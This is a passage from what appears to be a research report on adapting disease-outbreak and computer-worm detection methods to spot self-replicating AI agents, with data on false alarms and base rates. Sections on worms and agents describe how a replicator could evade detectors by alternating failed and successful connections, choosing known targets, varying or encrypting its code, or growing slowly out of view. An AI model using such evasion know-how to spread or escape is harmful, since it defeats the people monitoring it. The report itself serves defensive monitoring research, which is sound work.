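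Influenza epidemics were harder to detect from a single hospital's records. In *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, Gerbier-Colomban, Potinet-Pagliaroli and Metzger (2014) applied 54 versions of C1, C2 and C3 to nearly four years of records from an emergency department in Lyon. When they counted patients whom doctors had diagnosed with influenza, 16 versions detected every epidemic. The version with the fewest false alarms raised them on 74 of the 1,094 days outside epidemics, and detected epidemics an average of about ten days after their official start.

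Another version offered a better balance. It was only half a day behind the official start but raised false alarms on about one day in eight. It could still have helped the hospital, because the regional figures took a few days to appear. But the researchers chose it after seeing how all the versions performed on a handful of epidemics, so it would probably do less well in future seasons.

### What happened in working systems

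New York City's health department began collecting daily records from emergency departments in November 2001. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed every alarm for vomiting or diarrhoea up to August 2004. Of the 236 alarms, 98 covered the whole city and 138 were for a particular hospital or postal area.

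Seventy-three of the citywide alarms came during the yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, another stomach infection. A further rise in diarrhoea, after the August 2003 power cut, was probably real. The department didn't connect any of the 138 local alarms to an outbreak. Over the same period, it investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had heard about in other ways, and the system detected none of them.

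In 36 of the 49 outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In two others, many patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients went to the city's emergency departments, but for various reasons no alarm followed. Some went to hospitals outside the system, and others arrived over several days or weeks. In two outbreaks, staff recorded a group of patients under a label such as "school incident", which the computer could not match to a symptom.

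One missed outbreak made 150 schoolchildren ill, and 65 of them went to the same hospital, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was not in the system, so Balter and colleagues later obtained its data and ran the usual analysis. This produced an alarm for the school's postal area, with six cases of diarrhoea compared with an expected 0.2. They concluded that staff would probably have ignored the alarm, because 24 of the 138 earlier local alarms had involved a larger excess.

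Looking only at school-age children would have produced a clearer signal. But when Balter and colleagues simulated separate daily analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, the system raised 296 more alarms a year.

Some of the unexplained alarms may have been real outbreaks. Patients had usually gone home before anyone could collect a sample, and staff kept written records of only 20 of the 236 investigations. After a citywide alarm in February 2004, the department sent 20 sampling kits to clinics and got back samples from ten children. Four of the five samples tested for viruses contained norovirus, but the results took six weeks to arrive, and a delay that long in finding the cause limits the usefulness of an early alarm.

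England's system produces far more alarms because it covers many more conditions and places. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015, about 100 a day. An analyst scored each alarm for size, repetition and agreement with other data, and passed the more worrying ones to a senior epidemiologist. About one alarm in 1,000 led to public health action, and another six in 1,000 to closer monitoring.

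This works out to about 70 alarms that needed action in just over two years. Lake and colleagues don't report how many of these were outbreaks, or how many of them doctors had already noticed. They also trained a program to do the sorting, but it identified only 51.5% of the alarms that needed action, even though it could use the human experts' scores.

Systems that count confirmed diagnoses have had mixed results. *Implementation and Initial Analysis of a Laboratory-Based Weekly Biosurveillance System* describes a network in southern France that counts bacteria found in laboratory samples. Of its 5,915 alarms, 34 needed further investigation and 14 led to outbreak reports. *Electronic surveillance of outbreaks in Lebanon* describes a system that did better with far fewer alarms.

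| System | Period | Alarms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, vomiting and diarrhoea | November 2001 to August 2004 | 236 | 73 came during seasonal outbreaks, and one rise after a power cut was probably real; the system detected none of 49 known outbreaks |
| England, many conditions | August 2013 to October 2015 | 67,505 | About 70 needed action |
| Southern France, bacteria in laboratory samples | July 2013 to March 2016 | 5,915 | 34 needed investigation, and 14 became outbreak reports |
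| Lebanon, reported diseases | First 28 weeks of 2005 | 26 | Staff grouped them into 11 episodes and verified seven clusters, three of them from typhoid outbreaks |

Lebanon's alarms were for diseases such as typhoid and brucellosis, which are uncommon enough that a few extra cases in one district are unlikely to be due to chance. The French network also used specific diagnoses, but it monitored many kinds of bacteria, and each extra data stream adds another chance of a false alarm. For detecting AI agents, this favours a few streams with strict case definitions over many with vague ones.

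### Who noticed first?

There is no reliable overall figure for how often a statistical alarm detects an outbreak before an alert doctor or a laboratory does. The broadest review, *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues, 2022), covers 68 studies. Of these, 42 found that an early warning system worked well on its own, and 16 found it useful alongside other surveillance. But the review relied on each study's own conclusions, and 47 of the studies were retrospective, so they can show when an alarm would have gone off but not whether anyone would have believed it.

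The successes in the review mostly involve widespread illness. An Italian system based on emergency departments could alert officials 2.5 days earlier than local surveillance. A Korean study found that counts of patients with fever could predict influenza cases 14 days earlier than the routine system.

The algorithms were less successful at detecting local or unusual events. In Westchester County, near New York City, telephone calls from emergency department staff revealed several unusual events over nine months. An Australian system did not detect a possible whooping cough outbreak any earlier than ordinary reports from doctors and laboratories did. British researchers tested whether calls to a national health helpline would have revealed an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, an infection that can spread through drinking water. Even if nine in ten patients had called, the calls would have had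 only an even chance of raising an alarm before officials heard about the outbreak in other ways.

Waterborne outbreaks were one of the original reasons for building these systems. In 1993, officials in Milwaukee were alerted to a huge cryptosporidiosis outbreak by reports of widespread absence from work and school and a jump in sales of diarrhoea medicine. According to Balter and colleagues, later studies suggested that routine monitoring of such data could have revealed waterborne outbreaks weeks earlier. But in 2021, Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues wrote in *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* that evidence that the systems work was still lacking.

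A February 2026 review, Getsova and Rangelova's *Syndromic Surveillance*, is more favourable, though they call the evidence mixed. It found reports of alarms two to 14 days ahead of standard laboratory reporting. For emergency department data, it gives a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity (the share of negative cases correctly identified as negative) of 92%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Getsova and Rangelova selected examples instead of searching systematically and did not weight the studies by size or quality. Doctors can also report a suspected outbreak by telephone before any test result arrives, so an alarm that precedes laboratory reporting may still come after a doctor's warning.

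Doctors gave the first notice of COVID-19. Meckawy and colleagues cite a warning that Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, gave about abnormal pneumonia cases in December 2019. Getsova and Rangelova write that physicians in Wuhan reported a cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia on 31 December. China already had an automated alert system for infectious diseases, and two studies in Meckawy and colleagues' review had judged it effective, but neither review credits it with the first notice.

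A system that counts known diseases has no category for a new one. A few cases of pneumonia would also barely change a large city's winter total, but a doctor treating them could see that they were severe and had no obvious cause. The Wuhan warning is an example of event-based surveillance, which relies on unstructured reports such as news, rumours and tips instead of routine counts.

One American study in the review later suggested that COVID-like symptoms had begun to appear in October 2019. But nobody knew to look for that combination of symptoms at the time, and many other infections cause it. Meckawy and colleagues also note that many countries, including the United States, responded poorly to the human warning.

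For agents, an equivalent warning might come from an engineer who finds an unexplained model on a server and tells colleagues at other companies. Volunteers have already found apparent traces of agents on public websites without using an outbreak algorithm. The Wuhan case suggests that people are more likely to discover a new kind of replicator this way than through a count, especially while there are few copies.

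### Tracking known outbreaks and giving reassurance

Supporters of syndromic surveillance argue that it is useful for more than early detection. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, a history of the English service, credits major incidents with strengthening confidence in it. One was the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot, which threatened public health across a large part of south-east England. Officials already knew about the fire, but they needed to know whether it was making people ill.

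Counts can also reveal the size of a known outbreak. *DiD IT?*, which presents a tool for this purpose, cites a Swedish study in which calls to a health helpline suggested that an outbreak was ten times larger than officially reported. It also cites an evaluation which found that staff used syndromic surveillance to follow the effects of local incidents, not to routinely detect local outbreaks.

The argument for tracking seems sound and probably applies to agents. Once investigators have examined one copy, they can write a precise case definition, such as a particular login key or combination of model and harness. A daily count of matching machines would then show whether shutdowns were outpacing the agent's spread. Tracking a known agent is much easier than noticing an unknown one, although the agent might change the feature investigators were using to identify it.

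Using these systems to reassure people that there is no outbreak is harder to defend. Balter and colleagues report that New York's system provided reassurance during the 2001 anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican convention, when there was no citywide excess of patients. This was useful information only about large outbreaks. The same system missed all 49 known outbreaks of stomach illness, so a normal count was very weak evidence that no local outbreak was under way.

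A flat count would reassure an AI company or a government only about populations of replicators large and visible enough to change it. It could also mean, as with Palisade's decoys, that the detection method had stopped working. An operator could test for this by regularly releasing harmless test agents and checking that they appear in the data.

More recent accounts from the English team do not show how often the system detects outbreaks first. *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (2025) describes syndromic surveillance as an integral part of public health in many countries. It is based on interviews with team members and former senior colleagues who had supported the work. The interviewees are well placed to explain why the service survived, but they are not independent judges of its performance.

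### Which of these conditions would hold for agents?

Algorithms have detected outbreaks best when the baseline was low, the outbreak was large relative to it, and the data had a stable pattern. Some data streams for detecting agents would have a low baseline. Palisade's decoys recorded only three confirmed agents in more than 21 million attempts, so a few dozen agents in a week would stand out with any algorithm. The hepatitis A and Ross River virus studies suggest that a hidden Markov model or a negative binomial CUSUM would suit such a stream better than C1 or C2. Counts of cloud servers flagged as suspicious would be more like Seattle's busier streams, in which most outbreaks went undetected.

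A replicator that kept doubling would eventually produce enough cases to detect in almost any data stream it appeared in. Fast growth would also concentrate the new cases in a short period, which made outbreaks easier to detect in the Seattle study. But if the count had to double from its usual level to trigger an alarm, the replicator would already be widespread by then, especially if the provider flags only a fraction of the infected machines.

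Detection delays that are acceptable for a slow disease would also be too long for a fast replicator. The hidden Markov model's average delay of 7.3 days in the stricter test was about a quarter of hepatitis A's incubation period. A replicator that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold in that time. One that doubled every two hours could run out of vulnerable machines within the first day or two. Hourly counts would shorten the delay, but none of these studies tested the algorithms on hourly data.

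The shortage of long records counts against Farrington Flexible and would also rule out the regression that did best in Seattle. It may not matter much for a stream with almost no events, since the best CUSUM in the Ross River study needed only 28 days of data. But it would seriously hamper detection in a busy stream with weekly patterns.

A stable baseline is the least likely condition to hold, because lawful use of agents is growing and changing quickly. Noufaily and colleagues found that RAMMIE raised many more false alarms on some data streams with rising counts until the researchers added a term for the long-term trend. A regression can estimate a steady trend, but a new product that doubles agent traffic in a week would look much more like an outbreak.

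Investigators of AI agents would have one advantage over New York's health department, whose patients could go home before it investigated. A cloud provider that receives an alarm could preserve a suspicious server's disk and memory within minutes and check whether a model is running there, if the law and its contract with the customer allow it. If providers could confirm cases that quickly, they could accept more false alarms, and at higher false alarm rates even the simple algorithms detected most small outbreaks of hepatitis A.

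## Did statistical surveillance catch earlier computer worms?

Statistical surveillance caught few of the earlier worms in time. People noticed the largest outbreaks through mailing lists, failing networks and decoy machines. Researchers tried most statistical methods only afterwards, in simulations or on recorded traffic. The main exception is a system at a Californian university that found several new worms in live traffic before anyone announced them.

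### Epidemic models come to computing

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM, adapted the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. In their model, each computer can infect certain others, for instance because their users swap disks. An infected computer infects each of these at a rate β, and users clean it at a rate δ. If every computer can infect d others, the reproduction number is about βd/δ while most machines are clean.

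Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), analysed virus incidents in a large, stable group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident, partly because many had a reproduction number below 1. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially. The model could account for this if people exchanged software mostly within small circles, because an infected machine would soon run out of new machines to infect. In *Computers and epidemiology* (1993), Kephart, White and Chess also found that central reporting and response within an organisation was a very effective defence.

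Internet worms escaped the limits of the small circle by attacking addresses at random anywhere in the world. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of the Code Red worm with a standard epidemic equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of machines that each copy infects per hour at the start. Growth is exponential while a is small and slows as targets run out. On 19 July 2001, K was about 1.8, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. When the worm started spreading again on 1 August, K had fallen to about 0.7, so doubling took an hour. The code was the same, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers between the two dates.

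### Four worms and how people noticed them

| Worm | Early doubling time | Scale | How people first noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 to 37 minutes | About 360,000 web servers in 14 hours | Discussion on security mailing lists |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within 10 minutes | Networks failed under its traffic |
| Conficker, November 2008 | About 2 days (in January 2009) | Several million PCs | Researchers' decoy machines caught it |
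| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 minutes | About 65,000 devices in 20 hours, and later several hundred thousand | Malware researchers analysed samples of it |

*Inside the Slammer Worm*, a 2003 analysis by David Moore and colleagues, gives the doubling times of 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Conficker's figure is the roughest. It comes from the security company F-Secure's estimate that infections rose from 2.4 million to 8.9 million in four days, when the worm was already two months old and had several ways of spreading.

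Code Red's first version, which appeared on 13 July 2001, hardly spread because a programming mistake made every copy attack the same sequence of addresses, so its growth was linear. Staniford and colleagues recount that mailing list members suspected a new version on 19 July, that a mathematical analysis of the growth then supported the suspicion, and that taking the code apart confirmed it. Such informal discussion took at least hours, and Shigang Chen, a worm researcher at the University of Florida, told eWeek that the big worms were already widespread before the industry recognised them.

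Mirai, which infected home devices such as cameras and routers, shows that having the data is not enough to catch a worm early. Researchers monitoring unused internet addresses recorded its scans from 1 August 2016, but the first public description came at the end of that month. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues later reconstructed its growth curve in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). They separated Mirai's scans from other traffic using a quirk in its scanning code, which nobody knew about while the worm was doubling every 75 minutes.

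### Looking for a steady growth rate

Operators of a network telescope, a block of monitored but unused addresses, can count the scans that reach it, but a high count may come from a faulty program or one busy attacker. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed tracking the count's growth instead, because early on a worm grows by a constant proportion each minute and most other causes of a surge do not.

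They estimated this proportion, α, with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The underlying model is a step-by-step version of the epidemic equation:

I(t) = (1 + α) × I(t − 1) − β × I(t − 1)²

I(t) is the number of infected machines at minute t, and the β term slows growth as targets run out. The telescope records a small but constant share of the scans, so its scan count grows at the same rate as the number of infected machines. Every minute the filter predicts the next count from its current estimate of α, then moves the estimate part of the way towards a value that would have given the actual count. These corrections shrink as data accumulate.

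If the estimate settles at a positive value, the operator concludes that a worm is spreading. A sudden surge that levels off gives an estimate that fluctuates or returns to zero.

Zou and colleagues tested this on simulated versions of Code Red and Slammer, with a telescope of about a million addresses (one in every 4,096). The background was about 30 scans a minute, and the filter started when the count exceeded 59 for three minutes in a row. In one Code Red simulation, it started at minute 128. The estimate settled while the worm was spreading from 1% of the vulnerable machines (3,600) at minute 199 to 2% (7,200) at minute 223.

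A plain threshold of thirty extra scans a minute would have raised the alarm earlier than the filter did, at about 340 infected machines, or about 0.1% of the population. By the time the filter's estimate was steady, the number of infected machines had grown ten- to twentyfold.

In the Slammer simulation, the estimate had settled by the time the worm reached 1% of its targets, 45 seconds after it started. The worm infected most of the rest within three minutes, and Zou and colleagues concluded that only an automatic response could use such a warning.

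The simulations did not measure a false alarm rate, so it is unknown how much the delay reduced false alarms. The researchers took hourly noise figures from one network, scaled them up and drew random values from a bell curve. They had no noise data for Slammer, so they assumed the same values. Real background traffic is much less orderly, as shown by the tens of thousands of sessions that GreyNoise recorded from two addresses. The researchers also set no numerical rule for when an estimate had settled, so an operator would have had to judge that from a chart.

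An operator could also use the growth rate, α, early in an outbreak to estimate how large it would become. If each infected machine scans η random addresses a minute, the number of vulnerable machines is 2³² × α/η, where 2³² is the number of possible addresses. With α at 0.03 and η at 358, this gives 360,000.

### Judging a machine by its failed connections

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, examined one machine at a time. A machine that scans at random mostly tries addresses where nothing answers, while an ordinary machine usually tries addresses that are in use. They assumed that 80% of an ordinary machine's connections to new addresses succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's.

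A sequential test keeps a score of how likely a machine is to be a scanner, updates it after every connection, and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. The score starts at 1. A failed connection is four times as likely from a scanner (0.8/0.2), so it multiplies the score by 4, and a successful one divides it by 4. The targets were to detect 99% of scanners and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless machines, which puts the upper limit at 0.99/0.01, or 99. Above 99, the test classifies the machine as a scanner, and below 1/99 it classifies it as harmless. Three failures in a row give a score of 64 and four give 256, so detection takes at least four connections.

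The sequential test was run on a day of recorded traffic from each of two research laboratories in Berkeley. The larger laboratory already used a detector called Bro, which flagged a machine once it had tried 20 addresses. The sequential test caught every scanner that Bro had caught, after an average of 4 addresses instead of 21. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless machines, and 29 of those 33 were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on other people's requests). At the smaller laboratory, it flagged none of the 96 apparently harmless machines.

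Statistical surveillance missed some slow worms. At one site, 5 of the 32 machines known to carry web worms had contacted too few addresses that day for the method to classify them, as had 6 of 51 at the other site.

The accuracy figures are open to some doubt because nobody had a full list of the real scanners. Jung and colleagues classed unknown machines as suspect largely by their share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures, and they admit that the argument is "nearly circular." The test's success also created a new problem, because it flagged nearly 14,000 outside machines in a day at the larger laboratory, compared with 122 for Bro, and the laboratory had no way to block thousands of machines a day.

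*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) applied the test to an organisation's own network, to find infected machines. Such a machine behaves normally until it is infected, and a long record of successful connections would hide the change. The paper's solution is equivalent to the cumulative sum used in outbreak surveillance. The total never falls below zero, so past successes don't build up to offset later failures. With the paper's settings, a failed connection adds ln 3 to the total and a successful one subtracts ln 7. The alarm goes off at ln 19,800, which takes ten failures in a row. A fast worm could make thousands of connections before the system could tell whether the first ones had failed, so the paper also limits connections to new addresses. Each machine starts with ten credits, uses one for every new address it contacts and gets two back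 if the connection succeeds.

The test raised 34 alarms on two recordings from an internet provider, one with 404 active machines and the other with 451. Eleven were for infected machines, out of the 12 that researchers found by hand. Another 17 were for file-sharing programs, which also contact many computers that don't answer. The other six were false alarms, all in one 66-minute recording. Three of them came from mail servers, probably retrying undeliverable messages, and three from a failure on another network. A rival method that limited each machine's rate of new connections raised ten alarms and found five of the 12 infected machines.

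Neither test measures what share of the world's vulnerable machines a worm has reached, because each examines one machine at a time. But a worm that scans random addresses is unlikely to infect anything in ten connections. Code Red had 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, so ten attempts would have infected an average of 0.0008 machines. If every network had isolated infected machines after ten attempts, the worm would have died out immediately.

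Later work found a weakness in the assumption about legitimate machines. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examined the method in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because computers and services on many networks now come and go, so a legitimate connection attempt can fail when its target is no longer available.

### Looking for the same bytes everywhere

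*Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes EarlyBird, a system that detected worms from the content of network traffic rather than from scanning. In the worms the researchers knew of, every copy contained some identical code, usually the part that exploits the security flaw. EarlyBird therefore looked for a string of bytes that appeared often, came from many different addresses and went to many different addresses. It needed all three conditions to avoid flagging harmless traffic. A mail program that keeps checking for new messages repeats the same bytes, but only between two computers, and a mailing list sends one text to thousands of people from only a couple of servers.

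Storing every string on a busy network would take too much memory, so EarlyBird converted each run of 40 bytes into a short number, called a fingerprint, and tracked only about one fingerprint in 64. It chose them by a fixed rule, so it counted every appearance of any string it tracked. A worm with 200 bytes of constant code had a 92% chance of containing at least one tracked string. The chance rose to 99.6% with 400 bytes, and all worms known at the time had at least that much.

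Once a string had appeared often enough within a minute, the system began counting the addresses that sent it and the addresses that received it. When both counts passed their limits, the system reported the string and wrote a rule that a filter could use to block it.

EarlyBird ran on part of the University of California, San Diego network for eight months and detected every worm known to be active there. It also found Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B before their public disclosure, and hours or days before anyone had distributed a rule for detecting them. This is the best result for any of the three methods because EarlyBird detected real, new worms in live traffic. Singh and colleagues describe the false alarms as relatively few. Most came from spam and a Windows file-sharing protocol, and operators could put them on a list of exceptions because the same strings kept recurring.

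A monitor on one campus cannot show how far a worm has spread elsewhere, so there is no figure for the share of machines infected at detection. Singh and colleagues cite simulations in which a blocking rule created within an hour would be enough against a worm like Code Red, but a rule against Slammer would be needed in well under five minutes, perhaps within one minute.

### A disease control centre for the internet

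Staniford and colleagues ended their 2002 paper by proposing a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control" with six roles: to identify outbreaks, analyse the code quickly, fight infections, anticipate new routes of spread, build detectors for those routes, and make software more resistant. They wanted sensors across the internet, possibly in its main trunk lines, and agents that could block a worm automatically. They also saw obstacles in deciding who would control the blocking agents, who would have to host them, and who would pay if they cut off the wrong traffic.

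No single body ever took on all six roles. A research centre with a similar name, the Cooperative Center for Internet Epidemiology and Defenses, was set up in San Diego. *Internet Outbreaks*, a lecture Savage gave on its behalf, named Paxson and Staniford among the collaborators. The centre studied worms and defences but was not a public authority with its own sensors and powers. National response teams and security companies took over other parts of the work.

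Companies and researchers had to improvise a response to Conficker. They formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009, months after the worm appeared, and registered the web addresses it would use to fetch instructions before its makers could register them. This kept the makers from using much of the network of infected machines, but it did not remove the worm from them. By then the case for a permanent centre had weakened, because Windows now turned on its firewall by default and criminals preferred infections that drew little attention. The 2026 proposals for pooling evidence about AI agents revive much of the 2002 plan, and the questions about control and liability are still open.

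### Would the methods work on agents?

Defenders seem to have more time to detect self-replicating agents than they had with Slammer. Even under ideal conditions, the fastest agents in Palisade's tests took a little under an hour to double, which is between the doubling times of Code Red and Mirai. The Toronto worm was far slower. Zou and colleagues' filter needed three to four doublings after its first trigger to confirm Code Red. If it needed as many for a replicator that doubled every ten hours, it would confirm the spread within two days of the first trigger, but the number of copies would have grown roughly tenfold by then.

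AI agents would probably produce a much weaker signal than earlier worms did. A machine infected with Code Red hit Zou and colleagues' telescope about once every 11 minutes. An agent that attacked one random address every 50 minutes would hit it about once every 142 days, so it would take six million copies to add the 30 scans a minute that started the filter. An agent would be as visible as an old worm only if it ran an ordinary scanning program to find its targets.

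Staniford and colleagues anticipated something similar, which they called contagion worms. These worms spread only along connections that people make anyway. They pointed out that 5,800 computers at one university had exchanged files with about nine million outside addresses in one month. A worm that travelled with those files could have reached millions of machines without making an unusual connection.

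Choosing targets also defeats the original sequential test, because connections to servers that exist mostly succeed. Schechter and colleagues say their version would probably miss a worm that attacks addresses its host has already contacted. An agent could also make harmless visits to offset its failures. With Jung and colleagues' settings, one success exactly cancels one failure, so a scanner that alternated between them would never reach the limit. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) adds a test for machines that contact new addresses unusually fast, but this would be of little use against an agent that spends an hour on each address.

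However, agents also fail in other ways, such as when they try stolen passwords on one machine after another, as the Toronto worm did. A company could run the same cumulative sum on failed logins, using new failure probabilities for uninfected and infected machines. An agent can reduce its failures by choosing its attempts more carefully, but it can't avoid them all unless it already knows which passwords work. The sequential test therefore still seems useful to a company that controls its own login records, but it would be less useful to an outside observer, who sees only the connections.

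EarlyBird's method depends most directly on a signal an agent can change, the repetition of identical bytes in network traffic. An agent can write a different attack for each machine, and ordinary encryption hides even identical bytes from anyone watching the network. A replicator that carries its own weights sends the same gigabytes to every new machine, but it can encrypt that transfer too.

The method suits instructions that pass between assistants much better. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, chains tended to die out when the wording drifted, so an instruction that spreads well may need nearly constant text. A company that runs the assistants can read that text without breaking any encryption. The company could look for a passage that arrives in many users' documents and leaves in many others, which is EarlyBird's rule applied to sentences. If the instruction is only a link, the company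 would have a short but constant string to look for.

Zou and colleagues' filter depends on random scanning only because of the data they gave it. The same calculation would work on any count that rises in proportion to the number of copies, such as the number of hijacked GPU servers or abused keys. Even if an agent changes how it attacks, it can hide its growth rate only by growing more slowly or by staying out of the count. Zou and colleagues also suggest running several filters in parallel with different time steps, which would help when nobody knows whether copies double in an hour or a week.

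Two conditions would still have to hold. First, growth must be roughly exponential, and the Toronto worm's was not. When the number of copies rises by the same amount each day, the proportional growth rate keeps falling, so the estimate would drift downwards instead of settling. Second, harmless activity must not grow exponentially. Zou and colleagues thought this was a reasonable assumption about scans of unused addresses in 2003, but it is a poor one about AI agents, because a popular new product can also grow by a steady percentage every week.

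## How many alarms would be false?

Most alarms for spreading AI agents would probably be false, even with a good algorithm, because there would be no outbreak on most days.

Suppose a replicator is spreading on one day in 1,000, and the algorithm raises an alarm on 90% of these outbreak days and on 1% of quiet days. (To keep the arithmetic simple, sensitivity here means the share of outbreak days with an alarm, not the share of whole outbreaks detected.) Over 100,000 days, the 100 outbreak days would produce 90 alarms and the 99,900 quiet days would produce 999. So 999 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 92%, would be false.

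Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of days with an outbreak, s is the sensitivity and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, the share of alarms that are real is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083.

Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the algorithm caught every outbreak day, only 9% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%, or to 38% if the stricter threshold reduced sensitivity to 60%.

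| Share of days with an outbreak | Alarms that are real, at a 1% false alarm rate | Alarms that are real, at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI agents. But an alarm with an 8% chance of being real is still useful, because the probability of an outbreak was only 0.1% before the alarm.

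### Rare intruders

People often forget how rare an event is when they judge a positive test, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to programs that search computer logs for intruders. In its example, a small office network produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

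Axelsson expected staff to ignore such a detector. There were no experiments on security staff at the time, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In published tests, several intrusion detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the example allowed, although the best came close to that limit. The arithmetic still applies, although those detectors are long out of date.

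False alarms would have been a much bigger problem for Palisade's honeypot, which recorded 8 possible agents in 8,130,731 attempts. A test that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other attempts would have raised about 8,100 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would have been an agent. For even half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one attempt in a million.

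Reworr and Volkov's test met that standard on ordinary attacks, since it flagged only eight attempts in total. But an error rate of one in a million would by itself produce about eight false flags, so the test could be that accurate and still have found no agents.

A test that was wrong once in 1,000 attempts would also hide small rises. Its 8,100 false flags over three months would average about 90 a day, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it would take about 28 extra flags in a day to reach a limit of three standard deviations. If there were only eight false flags in three months, three would occur on the same day by chance about once in 25 years.

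### Hundreds of streams

False alarms multiply when an operator watches many data streams. If counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the baseline is known, the count exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations on 0.135% of quiet days. C1 and C2 raise false alarms much more often because they make rough estimates of the average and standard deviation from only seven days of counts. The error in the average alone increases the variance of the difference between today's count and the estimated average by a seventh.

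Statisticians allow for both errors with a t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has more extreme values. For seven days of data, it has six degrees of freedom, and a limit of 3 corresponds to 3/√(1 + 1/7), or 2.81, on its scale. Random variation alone would exceed this limit on about 1.5% of days. A provider with 500 streams would therefore get seven or eight false alarms a day, instead of two every three days. If the streams were independent, it would have a day without false alarms about once every six or seven years.

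To bring the rate back to 0.135%, the provider would have to raise the limit to 5.2 estimated standard deviations. With a baseline of 20 flags, the limit would typically be about 23 flags above the average instead of 13. A longer baseline would reduce false alarms with less loss of sensitivity. With 28 days of data, the original limit gives false alarms on about 0.3% of days, or fewer than two a day across 500 streams, as long as the baseline stays steady for those 28 days.

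Across the 12,000 English streams that Noufaily and colleagues describe, a rate of 1.5% would mean about 180 false alarms a day.

Engineers often describe false alarms by the average run length, the average time until an alarm when nothing is wrong. If days are independent, this is one divided by the daily false alarm rate, or about 740 days at 0.135% and 65 days at 1.5%. A stream with a 740-day average still has a 39% chance of a false alarm in its first year, and among 500 such streams the first would come after about a day and a half.

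An operator who wanted only one false alarm a month from all 500 streams would need an average run length of 15,000 days, or 41 years, for each stream. That requires a limit of 3.8 standard deviations if the baseline is known, but more than nine if it is estimated from seven days of data, and only a very large jump would exceed nine.

Raising every limit ignores how many streams are high on the same day. False discovery rate control uses this information to limit the expected share of false alarms among each day's alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

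1. For each stream, it calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least as high as today's.
2. It ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. It compares the probability at rank k with k × q/m, where m is the number of streams and q is the share of false alarms that the operator accepts.
4. It finds the highest rank that meets its limit, and raises an alarm for that stream and every stream ranked above it in the list.

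With 500 streams and q set at 10%, a single unusual stream is flagged only if its probability is 0.0002 or less. If twenty streams are high together, all of them are flagged if each has a probability of 0.004 or less. This would help detect a replicator that spread across many providers and slightly raised the count at each.

However, the procedure does not solve the problem of rare outbreaks. On a quiet day every alarm is false, so the procedure can only limit how often quiet days have any alarms, in this example to at most 10% of them. If outbreaks are under way on one day in 1,000, there could still be about 100 days with false alarms for every outbreak day. The 10% limit applies to an average over all days, including the many with no alarms.

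### A system that has never detected an attack

Since 2003, the United States has used BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas, to watch for a very rare event, a terrorist release of germs such as those that cause anthrax and tularemia. Technicians collect the samplers' filters, usually once a day, and laboratories test them for the germs' genetic material. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 149 BioWatch alarms from 2003 to 2014. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health.

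But the error rate was very low. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the programme, reports in *BioWatch* (2026) that laboratories now test 235,000 filter samples a year. If the number was similar in earlier years, they tested about 2.8 million samples over those twelve years, and about one in 19,000 led to a false alarm.

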